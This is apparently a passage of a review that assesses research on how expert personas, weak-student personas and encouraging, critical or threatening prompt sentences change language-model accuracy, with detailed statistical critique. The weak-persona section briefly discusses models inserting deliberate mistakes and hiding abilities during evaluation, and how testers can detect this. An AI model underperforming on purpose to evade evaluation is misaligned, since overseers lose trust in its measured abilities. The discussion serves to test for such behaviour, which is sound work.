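The division into recall and style partly conflicts with the paper's own results. The researchers list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from pre-training, yet reasoning scores rose. They attribute this to the structured format of good reasoning answers, but good mathematics answers are structured too, and mathematics scores fell. Science questions depend on facts at least as much as humanities questions do, yet science scores rose and humanities scores fell. The account predicts very little if one can assign a category to either side after seeing its result.

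The category scores are also imprecise, because each is based on only ten requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 7.40 ± 0.58 without a persona and 6.75 ± 1.0 with an expert persona, so the ranges overlap heavily. In the same results, the extraction score rose by 0.20, not 0.65.

The results for Mistral 7B contradict the account more directly. Matched expert personas lowered its scores in all eight MT-Bench categories, including extraction (from 8.98 to 6.25) and role-play (from 8.60 to 7.05), both of which should have improved under the account. Its accuracy on MMLU, which should have suffered, fell by only 1.4 points.

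With a persona in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 46.3% on MMLU as a whole and from 77.3% to 21.8% on its social science questions. Guessing would get 25% on those questions, so forgotten knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers didn't let models write out answers on MMLU, but compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. The persona may have made some letters more probable regardless of the question. The persona used for the social science questions was a helpful assistant, not a social scientist, and it lowered accuracy on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%.

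Part of Llama's loss may come from removing the model's default system prompt. The baseline kept that prompt, and deleting it without adding a persona lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.4 points, to 64.0%.

Zheng and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B insensitive to all 162 of their roles on MMLU questions, but Hu and colleagues tested a model of the same family and size on the same benchmark and found that a label of a few words lowered its score by 3.6 points. Hu and colleagues put the persona before five solved examples and scored the probabilities of the answer letters, and such details may determine whether a short role lowers the score. The results fit the view that expert personas rarely help models recall facts, but they don't show that the personas generally impair recall.

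The effect was clearer on tasks where the persona was itself a relevant instruction. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around safety training, the long safety monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. But that persona was a direct instruction to watch for harmful requests, so the increase is not an effect of claimed ability.

Since personas helped on some requests and hurt on others, Hu and colleagues trained models to use them selectively, a method they call PRISM. Each model answered practice questions with and without a persona and judged which answer was better. The researchers then trained a small add-on to reproduce the better answers without the persona text, and a switch to turn the add-on off where it would not help. In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average score across all the benchmarks from 71.8 to 73.5, while always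 using the matched expert persona raised it to 72.2. The switch activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions.

### Personas without relevant expertise

If claimed expertise improves answers, a mathematician persona should help with mathematics more than a writer persona does. Hu and colleagues tested this by trying every persona on every category. The table compares the matched expert with the average over all 12 personas, which is the expected result of picking one at random. The table's Qwen2.5-7B figures differ slightly from those in the comparison of lengths.

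| Model | MMLU, no persona (%) | Random persona | Matched expert | MT-Bench, no persona (1–10) | Random persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 |
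| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 |

The matched expert and the random persona usually had similar effects, whether they raised or lowered the score. On MT-Bench, their scores never differed by more than 0.2 points. On MMLU, scores with the expert persona were 2.1 points higher than with the random one for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B.

This is clearest in the reasoning-distilled models. Every persona, whatever its field, raised their average scores for reasoning, coding and science. In the distilled Llama, the matched expert raised the reasoning score from 5.35 to 6.35, and a random persona with no relevant skill achieved nearly all of that gain, raising it to 6.24. Developers had trained these models on reasoning text that came mostly from these three categories. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured context triggers the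 trained habit of reasoning at length, and that the persona's claimed expertise is largely irrelevant.

The control supports the claim about expertise better than the claim about context. All 12 personas described someone competent and careful, so a random persona isn't the same as random text. Separating length from content would require a passage of equal length on an unrelated topic, such as the weather. Kong and colleagues report that extra length did not explain their gains on AQuA, although they tested a different kind of model. Personas also failed to help the distilled models on MMLU, where the scoring method did not allow the models to reason before answering.

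These results suggest that an expert label does little to raise the weight on skilled writers in the mixture formula, or that this weight is already high.

### Accuracy in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Zheng and colleagues tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found no steady trend with size. More of their roles lowered accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, while Qwen2.5 72B was as insensitive to the roles as Qwen2.5 7B.

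In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the benefit of ExpertPrompting in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many benchmark questions contain errors, so they selected 150 sound ones from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Telling the models to answer as experts raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Gains like those on AQuA in 2023 are therefore unlikely for these models, though a gain of a point or two remains possible. The result is compatible with what Xu and colleagues measured, since GPT-4 could rate a fuller answer higher even if it is no more accurate.

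Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the role that had worked best in the cheaper GPT-4o mini, tried it in three positions in the prompt and kept the best. Compared with the better of two prompts without a role, GPT-4.1's score changed by between −1.2 and +2.4 points on six of the seven benchmarks. On the seventh, OpenBookQA, which combines elementary science facts with common sense, it rose by 7.2 points. But the expert prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on OpenBookQA slightly and GPT-4o mini's by almost 8 points, so the gain doesn't look like a general benefit of telling a model that it is an expert.

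None of these larger models is a reasoning model. The results from the small distilled models may not apply to frontier reasoning models, because developers train frontier reasoning models directly with rewards for correct answers, on far more varied tasks. If a model already reasons at length on every hard question, extra context should trigger less additional reasoning, so a persona should help less. Testing this prediction would require comparing a bare expert claim with several neutral prompts on a few hundred hard problems, using a frontier reasoning model.

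### Open-ended answers

An expert persona can make a visible difference on questions with no single right answer, which are much of what people ask. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. A bare claim such as "You are an expert economist" raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05.

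Longer role descriptions moved depth and clarity further in opposite directions, to about 3.9 for depth and 4.5 for clarity. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. Simply telling the model that it is an expert slightly raised the overall score when users wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, but lowered it by about 0.1 when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation.

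In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They collected real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task, and made two versions of each request, with and without the role. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. There were about 1,340 pairs per model.

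One prompt was for a framework and Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. When the prompt gave no role, the answer described a generic prediction pipeline. When it included the words "as a data scientist", the answer covered methods for handling rare cases and for explaining predictions to clinicians. It also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the average effects were much smaller.

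| Model | Change in expert depth (1–5 scale) | Change in completeness of procedures (1–5 scale) | Change in requests with every format rule followed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen3.5 models | +0.92 to +0.99 | +0.63 to +0.80 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | −20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −17 |

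Expert depth meant reasoning about priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases that went beyond a generic explanation. It rose clearly in six of the eight models, but hardly at all in Llama 3.3 70B and not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the gain came from longer answers. In the Qwen models, where the persona lengthened answers the most, depth rose by an average of 0.97 overall and 0.46 among pairs of answers of similar length.

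A Qwen model did the grading, so the researchers had three other models regrade 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. All three also gave the persona answers higher scores for depth, although the difference was only 0.05 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen and Gemini scored the persona answers slightly higher on correctness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored them slightly lower. The study is therefore good evidence that personas can make answers look more like an expert's, but not that they make the content more accurate.

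When the largest Qwen model answered with a persona, the researchers found 321 cases, or 7.3% of responses, in which it added details that neither the prompt nor the conversation supported. About a third were statistics, a quarter were names of people, products or institutions, and the rest included citations and web addresses. The researchers did not check these details against outside sources, so some may have been true.

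The 7.3% is the rate with a persona, not the increase the persona caused. On the 1–5 scale for avoiding unsupported specifics, this model's score fell only from 4.78 to 4.75, which could be chance. Scores fell a little in most of the other models and rose slightly in GPT-5.4. Among the Qwen models, the decline disappeared after an adjustment for answer length. Personas seem to lead to unsupported specifics mainly by making answers longer and more detailed, which gives a model more chances to invent something.

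The effect on format rules was larger and appeared in every model. Ji and colleagues added the same rules, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase, to both versions of each request and checked compliance with a program. The share of requests in which GPT-5.4 followed every rule fell from 78% to 58%. The longer answers did not account for the decline. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as required keywords, and less for rules about titles and section labels.

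Many benchmarks give credit for an answer only if it appears in a set format. An expert persona could therefore lower a model's score by making it follow the format less often, even if it solves just as many problems. A tester can check for this by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, or by scoring the format separately from the solution.

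## Telling a model that it is weak

Telling a model that it is an expert adds little accuracy, but the mixture formula suggests that telling it that it is weak could lower accuracy by more. Much of the evidence comes from education research, where researchers want simulated pupils so that teachers can practise teaching and exam writers can test questions. They tell models to answer as children, beginners or struggling students and hope that the scores will fall, but the scores of recent models usually fall very little.

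### Models that play children

*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 short conversations with a parent. Each conversation ended with a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children over four and a half correctly say the cupboard.

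Older simulated children generally answered correctly more often and used more complex language. But GPT-4 usually solved the Maxi task even when simulating a one-year-old. One such reply, "Cup-cup! Choco!", gave the right answer in convincing baby talk.

Some prompts first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children's understanding develops. In one of these conversations, the model added that a two-year-old wouldn't grasp what Maxi knows and would expect him to look where the chocolate was last left, "i.e., the cupboard". The chocolate was in the drawer by then, so the model gave the right answer by accident while trying to make a child's mistake.

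Other prompts did not mention an age but began with about 100 lines of real conversation between a parent and a child, from which the models picked up the child's level. Milička and colleagues call this the most effective way to simulate an age group, though they report that GPT-4 was too accurate with it. The result somewhat supports the idea that samples of a person's language influence a model more than a statement about ability does.

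One can object that these experiments show nothing about the model's own ability, because only the simulated child lacks the skill. Milička has since accepted much of this objection. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024), he calls the earlier title a "semantic shortcut" for the claim that people can use a model to simulate entities with various abilities. In his view, saying that a model "cannot" do something means only that nobody has found a character based on the model that can do it.

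The objection is correct that a weak persona does not lower the capability ceiling, but it does not account for the size or cause of the drop in the measured score.

### Pupils' scores and models' scores

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected over 71,000 reading test answers from 2,359 pupils aged 8 to 11 in Norwegian schools. To compare models with these children, they then told six models to answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would" and added that the student might not always be right.

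The pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%. The models averaged between 95.6% (Mixtral 8x22B) and 98.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash), with GPT-5.4 at 97.4%. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian changed the score by only 0.3 points for the two models Balog and Bakken tested.

They report no scores without the persona, so its exact effect is unknown. But those scores couldn't exceed 100%, so the persona lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 2.6 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by at most 1.5. By the mixture formula, if GPT-5.4 had answered either like an average pupil or perfectly, it would have answered like the pupil only about 8% of the time.

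*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral baseline. The study compared seven ways of prompting a model on 377 multiple-choice algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for three of the five student profiles.

| Prompt | Near-expert student (%) | Average student (%) | Struggling student (%) |
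|---|---|---|---|
| No student described | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Description of the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Description, with step-by-step reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Description, with two worked examples | 100 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| List of mastered and missing skills | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Skill level from 1 to 5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| List of skills, with the model as a teacher predicting the student's answer | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 |

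No prompt lowered accuracy to more than 14 points below the ceiling. An and colleagues ran only the first two prompts on other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini also scored 100% when the prompt described no student, and scored between 99.2% and 99.7% for every student profile, including the struggling student.

Gemini answered 12 fewer of the 377 questions correctly when the prompt included the plain description of a struggling student. That drop is larger than expected from chance, but it disappeared when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model could evidently solve those 12 questions with the description still in its prompt.

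The two largest drops came from prompts to predict which answer a given student would choose. A model that replies with a likely mistake has followed the prompt, so these drops are poor evidence that describing a weak student makes a model weaker.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and over 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT. The models answered both with no persona and as weak, average and strong students.

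The weak-student prompt lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average across the 84 combinations of model and exam. Accuracy fell in 47 combinations, rose in 35 and stayed the same in two. The largest fall was 5.5 points, for Llama 2 13B on the medical exam, while GPT-5's accuracy never changed by more than one point. Li and colleagues said little in the prompt about what a weak student is like because they wanted to test what the models already associated with the term. More detailed prompts might have had larger effects.

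Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that models often did worse on difficult academic questions when told to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler. The tests used one set of nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another of 300 similarly difficult ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Wharton's summary of the research, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, reports that the toddler prompt consistently lowered accuracy, while the effect of the layperson prompt varied by model.

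The contrast has at least two possible explanations. One is that a toddler is a far more extreme character than a weak student, and no toddler could attempt a PhD-level question. Another is the difficulty of the questions. A model that solves school algebra easily may still get the answer right after a careless or shortened solution, but on a very hard question the same lapse could lead to a wrong answer. If so, easy tests understate how much a weak persona can harm performance.

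### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone with partial knowledge. A model told to play a child who has never learned to borrow in subtraction still has the method available, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Yuan and colleagues argue that this knowledge still shapes the model's reasoning when it plays a novice. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

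Stronger models might resist weak personas more because post-training rewards correct answers, so a correct answer may remain the most probable output whatever the persona. Step-by-step reasoning may also lead to the right answer before the model makes the character's mistake, which would explain the perfect scores on SAT algebra.

A strong model may also be poor at estimating what people find difficult. Li and colleagues looked at the hardest third of the medical questions for students and found that over 90% of the models solved 70% of them. They call this the "curse of knowledge".

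The school data don't show that the pupil persona affects stronger models less. Newer and larger models did score higher as pupils, which seems to support the paradox. GPT-4o mini averaged 95.8% and GPT-5.4 averaged 97.4%. But a stronger model would probably score higher without any persona too.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of its knowledge, reasoning and misconceptions, and the researchers chose conversations in which the model broke this profile at least once. In 67% of the breaks in a lesson on subtraction with borrowing, the model showed knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had.

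They then took moments in the subtraction lesson and a science lesson when GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much ability, and tested several models on them. More capable models generally broke the profile less often. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. When the prompt included the conversation, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with high reasoning effort than with none.

In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again in 62% of cases when it received only the teacher's last question, and in 88% when the researchers replayed the whole exchange. Every case was one that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so these rates don't show how often such breaks happen in ordinary use, and they put it at a disadvantage against the other models.

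The two sets of results may be compatible. "Act like a fifth grader" doesn't specify any mistake, so a model has to work out what a fifth grader would get wrong. A profile that describes a faulty method gives the model a procedure to follow, and stronger models tend to follow detailed instructions better. If this explanation is right, a stronger model would be harder to weaken with a vague label but easier to weaken with a precise description. Testing this would require giving the same models both kinds of prompt on the same questions.

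### Lost accuracy, inserted errors and changed style

A weak persona can have three effects. The model may become worse at solving problems, for instance because it writes shorter, sloppier solutions. It may still be able to solve them but insert mistakes because the prompt calls for them. Or it may change only its style and give the right answer in a child's words, as in "Cup-cup! Choco!". Testers care about the difference because a model that can insert mistakes on request might also be able to hide an ability during an evaluation.

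A style change is easy to recognise because it doesn't change the score. Lost accuracy and inserted errors are harder to tell apart, but it helps to look at which questions the model gets wrong. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 35 to 52 − 27, instead of 25, but will get 58 − 23 right because it requires no borrowing. The pupil's errors occur only on problems with borrowing, and the wrong answers are predictable. Someone who spoils a third of the answers at random could reach the same total, but the errors would fall on both kinds of problem.

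Yuan and colleagues include this in their requirements for a faithful simulation. The model should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, its mistakes should follow from the stated gaps in knowledge, and it should perform at the student's level on everything else.

Balog and Bakken told two models that they were below-average readers who got about 65–70% of questions right and should make realistic mistakes on the harder ones, then measured where the errors fell. Llama 3.3 70B scored about as high as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite largely followed the instruction, and its accuracy fell by at least 21 points. It had scored 97.2% with the ordinary pupil persona, so it could answer nearly all the questions, and most of the new errors were probably deliberate.

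The table shows how well Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the pupils under different conditions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for the model and the pupils, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Source of the answers | Distance from pupils' average score (points) | Rank correlation with pupils' difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.85 |
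| Ordinary fifth-grader persona | 28.5 | 0.22 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary persona, with right answers spoiled at random | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Persona answering from four remembered facts | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.32 |

Randomly changing about 29% of the right answers to wrong ones matched the pupils' average almost exactly, but the correlation was close to zero. The model that inserted its own errors did better, with a correlation of 0.32. But random guessing did equally well, probably because guesses mostly fail on questions that require ticking several boxes, which pupils also find hard. So there is little evidence that the model could predict which questions a child would miss.

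The "four remembered facts" condition produced a real loss of accuracy. The researchers had the model write down up to four facts from the text, then removed the text and asked the question. The model got questions wrong because it no longer had the information. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well, so the shortage of information seems to matter more than the model's judgement of what a child would remember. Even this loss did not fall mainly on the questions that pupils found hard.

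An and colleagues used a simpler measure of location. Two of their student profiles had gaps in particular skills, so they compared error rates on questions that tested a student's weak and strong skills:

$$\text{gap} = \text{error rate on weak skills} - \text{error rate on strong skills}$$

A student with a real gap should have a clearly positive value. When the model received a list of the student's skills and answered as the student, the value was −0.3 points for one profile and 1.0 for the other. Asking the model to predict the answer as a teacher raised these only to 1.0 and 3.0 points. So even the prompt that lowered accuracy most produced errors that barely matched the student's profile.

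An and colleagues got larger gaps, of 21.7 and 7.9 points, when they didn't let the model decide whether a simulated student answered correctly. They gave each student a probability of knowing each of 864 facts and procedures, used random draws to determine whether each answer would be correct, and had the model write only the explanation. As a control, they scattered the same number of errors at random, which gave gaps of 6.2 and 0.1 points. Because random errors alone can produce a gap of 6 points, the 7.9 is much weaker evidence than the 21.7. They had no data from real students, so the test shows only that the errors match the designed profile.

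Models can learn a person's weaknesses better from records of what they did than from descriptions. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the moves of 30 online chess players, including their mistakes. GPT-5.4, when prompted to play the part of each player, chose the same move 23% of the time. A model trained first on many players' games and then on the individual's own games chose the same move 51% of the time. The 23% figure doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 played better than the players or made different mistakes.

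All these comparisons are limited as tests of lost accuracy, because questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. Li and colleagues found that the rank correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. If a persona really weakens a model, the new errors should fall on questions that are hard for the model, which may be easy for a ten-year-old.

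A better test would start by giving the model each question many times with a neutral prompt. If the persona then causes errors mainly on questions the model sometimes got wrong, the model has probably lost accuracy. If it causes errors on questions the model always got right, the model is probably making them on purpose. For reasoning models, a tester can also check whether the correct answer appears in the working before a wrong final answer.

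### Saying "you are bad at this" without a persona

Researchers have published few tests in which they tell a model that it is bad at a task without also giving it a character to play. A request to imitate a weak student is an instruction to make mistakes, while "you are bad at mathematics" could be just a description. We therefore can't tell from the results above how much accuracy a model would lose from the description alone.

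Wu and colleagues found that models answered "I don't know" more often after training on the belief that they are incapable than after training on the opposite belief. This effect came from training rather than prompting, and the same researchers found that the effects of the two can differ. They estimated how strongly a given belief affected the models' choices among replies expressing different beliefs about the self.

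When the belief was only a persona description in the prompt, the estimate fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after adjusting for how closely each reply resembled the description. In models trained on reactions that came from the belief, it was still 0.51 after the same kind of adjustment. The prompted models may therefore have preferred replies that sounded like the prompt, without adopting a wider belief about themselves. The models were choosing among ready-made replies, so these results don't show whether they would solve fewer problems.

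*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) found that some critical remarks also lowered models' ratings of their own ability. A lower self-rating could accompany worse answers, more refusals or only more modest wording, so an experimenter would have to measure accuracy separately.

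## Encouragement, criticism and pressure

Users also try to motivate models by writing "you can do this", daring them to prove themselves, scolding them or threatening to delete them. Many of these remarks state or imply an expectation about the model's ability. For example, "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes" implies that the model has already made some, which is evidence of low skill under the mixture formula. Threats and displays of emotion that imply nothing about ability aren't strictly expectation framing, but most experiments test them alongside remarks that are.

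### EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes EmotionPrompt, a method that adds one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to a prompt. The paper reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple language tasks from Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

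Both headline figures match the scores of the best sentences, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Averaged over all 11 sentences, the gains were tiny. With ordinary prompts and no worked examples, the score rose from 51.65 to 51.98 on the simple tasks and from 10.16 to 10.61 on the harder ones. The 115% is the average of a 17% rise with prompts written by people and a 213% rise with prompts written by a program. The 213% rise was from 2.4 to 7.5, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert.

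The sentences also differed in the instructions they contained. The one that worked best on BIG-Bench combined an appeal to the user's career with instructions for the model to give a confidence score and explain its main reasons. An instruction to explain could raise accuracy without any emotional appeal.

A year later, *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ten discouraging sentences with phrases such as "beyond your skill". Its headline gains of 13% and 46% also come from the best-performing sentences. The average score on Instruction Induction fell from 56.1 to 54.4 without worked examples in the prompt, but rose from 59.5 to 64.2 with five.

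EmotionPrompt also raised scores more when the prompt contained examples, by 2.1 points on average. If encouragement and discouragement both help in the same setting, the expectation they express is probably not the reason. Differences in set-up between the two papers affected scores much more than any of the added sentences did. With five examples and no added sentence, Llama 2 scored 5.1% on Instruction Induction in the first paper and 59.4% in the second.

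Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested "positive thinking" on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They built 60 system prompts from parts such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", and tried them on three open models with up to 100 questions. When the models reasoned step by step, the 60 prompts raised accuracy by an average of 5 points for Mistral 7B and 3 points for Llama 2 70B, and lowered it by 2 points for Llama 2 13B. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of almost 5 points. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

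### Eighteen sentences in three tones

These papers used unrelated sentences, so their results can't show whether praise works better than criticism. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* describes a more systematic comparison. Chen and colleagues borrowed from psychology the idea that people perform better when they believe they can do a task. They chose six topics, including the accuracy of the answer, the model's competence and its progress, and wrote an encouraging, a provocative and a critical sentence about each. For accuracy, the sentences were "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", "Show me the right answer." and "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes."

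They tested the 18 sentences on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2022 or 2023. Of the 23 tasks, 14 came from Instruction Induction and nine from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier models did poorly. On those nine tasks, GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 56.6% with no added sentence, 60.0% with an encouraging one, 58.4% with a provocative one and 58.5% with a critical one.

All three tones seem to help, but much of the gain came from one task. In this task, seven people each hold an object and swap in pairs, and the model has to work out which object a given person ends up with.

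| Tasks | Accuracy with no added sentence (%) | Change with encouragement (points) | Change with provocation (points) | Change with criticism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 56.6 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 20.4 | +13.0 | +20.6 | +15.9 |
| Average of the other eight | 61.1 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

Without the tracking task, provocation and criticism made almost no difference on average.

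The gains on the tracking task are too large to be chance, but tone doesn't explain them well, because different encouraging sentences raised accuracy to anywhere from 22.0% to 51.2%. More likely, some sentences led GPT-3.5 to write down each swap before answering, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that a teacher role led ChatGPT to go through a list of words one by one.

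Llama 2's results on the same task probably reflect a problem with the form of its answers. The question offers seven options, so random guessing would score about 14%, but Llama 2 scored 2.4% with no added sentence. It must often have given no valid answer, or favoured wrong options for some reason unrelated to the swaps. With the added sentences it scored between 11.6% and 14.5%, no better than guessing. Llama 2 also gained about 10 points on a task about what a pronoun refers to. On the other seven tasks, its average gain was 0.4 points with encouragement, 1.2 with provocation and 0.7 with criticism.

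The result for encouragement in GPT-3.5 is harder to dismiss as chance. Accuracy rose on all eight other tasks, by between 0.9 and 4.1 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight rising would be 1 in 256. However, the experiment did not test a neutral sentence of similar length, so the gain could come from adding almost any friendly text.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the tasks by each model's original accuracy. They expected the largest gains on moderately difficult tasks, where accuracy was between 60% and 85%, because people are thought to learn most from hard but manageable challenges. Llama 2 gained 6.5 to 9.6 points on these tasks and Vicuna gained 4.1 to 5.8, more than on easier or harder ones, but each of these two models had only four tasks in this group. GPT-3.5 had five, and encouragement raised its accuracy more on the hardest group (3.3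 points) than on the middle one (2.5 points). The tracking task alone accounts for half of that 3.3-point gain.

The researchers tested the sentences against each other for significant differences, but not against the original prompt, so the tests don't establish that any tone beats adding no sentence. The eighteen sentences also make 153 pairs for each model, and about eight of these would differ at the 5% level by chance.

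Some of GPT-3.5's replies suggest that a remark can also lower a score by leading the model to reply without a final answer, which a scoring program would mark wrong even if the model could solve the problem. When a sentence challenged its status as the best assistant, GPT-3.5 often responded with arguments that it was the best instead of answering the question. After criticism on harder tasks, it sometimes analysed the problem but gave no final answer.

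### Picking the best of several sentences

For each task, Chen and colleagues also report the highest score among the six sentences in each tone. On this measure, encouragement raised GPT-3.5's average on BIG-Bench Hard from 56.6% to 64.6%, a gain of 8.0 points instead of 3.4. Part of the extra gain comes from choosing the best sentence after seeing the scores.

Suppose that six sentences are equally useless and that their scores differ only by chance. Some will still score higher than others. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution with mean μ, the expected value of the highest is

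$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 1.27\,SE$$

A score of 60% on 250 questions, the usual size of a BIG-Bench Hard task, has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If six sentences added to the prompt had no effect, the best-scoring one would still appear to add about 1.27 × 3.1 = 3.9 points. With 11 sentences, as in EmotionPrompt, the multiplier is about 1.59 and the apparent gain is 4.9 points.

These figures are upper limits here, because all six sentences were tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all six scores rise together, which doesn't favor any one sentence. Only chance variation that differs between sentences can give one of them the top score by luck.

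For example, a model might always get 125 of the 250 questions right, always get 75 wrong, and have an even chance on the remaining 50. Its expected score is still 60%, but its results can differ between sentences only on those 50 questions. The standard error is therefore 1.4 points, and the best of six sentences would appear to add about 1.8 points.

On the eight tasks other than object tracking, GPT-3.5's best-of-six scores were 3.0 to 4.8 points above the six-sentence averages, depending on the tone. That is probably more than chance would produce, so some sentences may have suited some tasks better. Users can benefit from this only if they know in advance which sentence to use.

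Picking the best-scoring prompt can inflate its measured effect, so the usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. For Llama 2 70B, Battle and Gollapudi's best positive-thinking prompt scored 70% on the 100 questions used to choose it and only 39% on 100 others. Selection can't explain most of this drop, because even the worst of the 60 prompts scored 62% on the first set, so picking the best one could have inflated the score by only a few points. The second set was probably harder, or something else about the test changed.

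### Nine framings and their standard errors

In October 2025, a researcher published a test of nine short framings, each one or two sentences long, on six open models. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The framings included flattery, guilt, urgency, a threat to end the session and the instruction "Adopt the voice of a PhD-level expert and be rigorous and precise". Each model took three benchmarks once with each framing. The table shows the median effects as percentages of the score without framing.

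| Benchmark | Lowest and highest effect of the nine framings (%) | Standard error of a score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | −6.8 to −1.2 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −12.0 to +2.4 | 4.0 |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | −1.5 to +3.6 | 2.8 |

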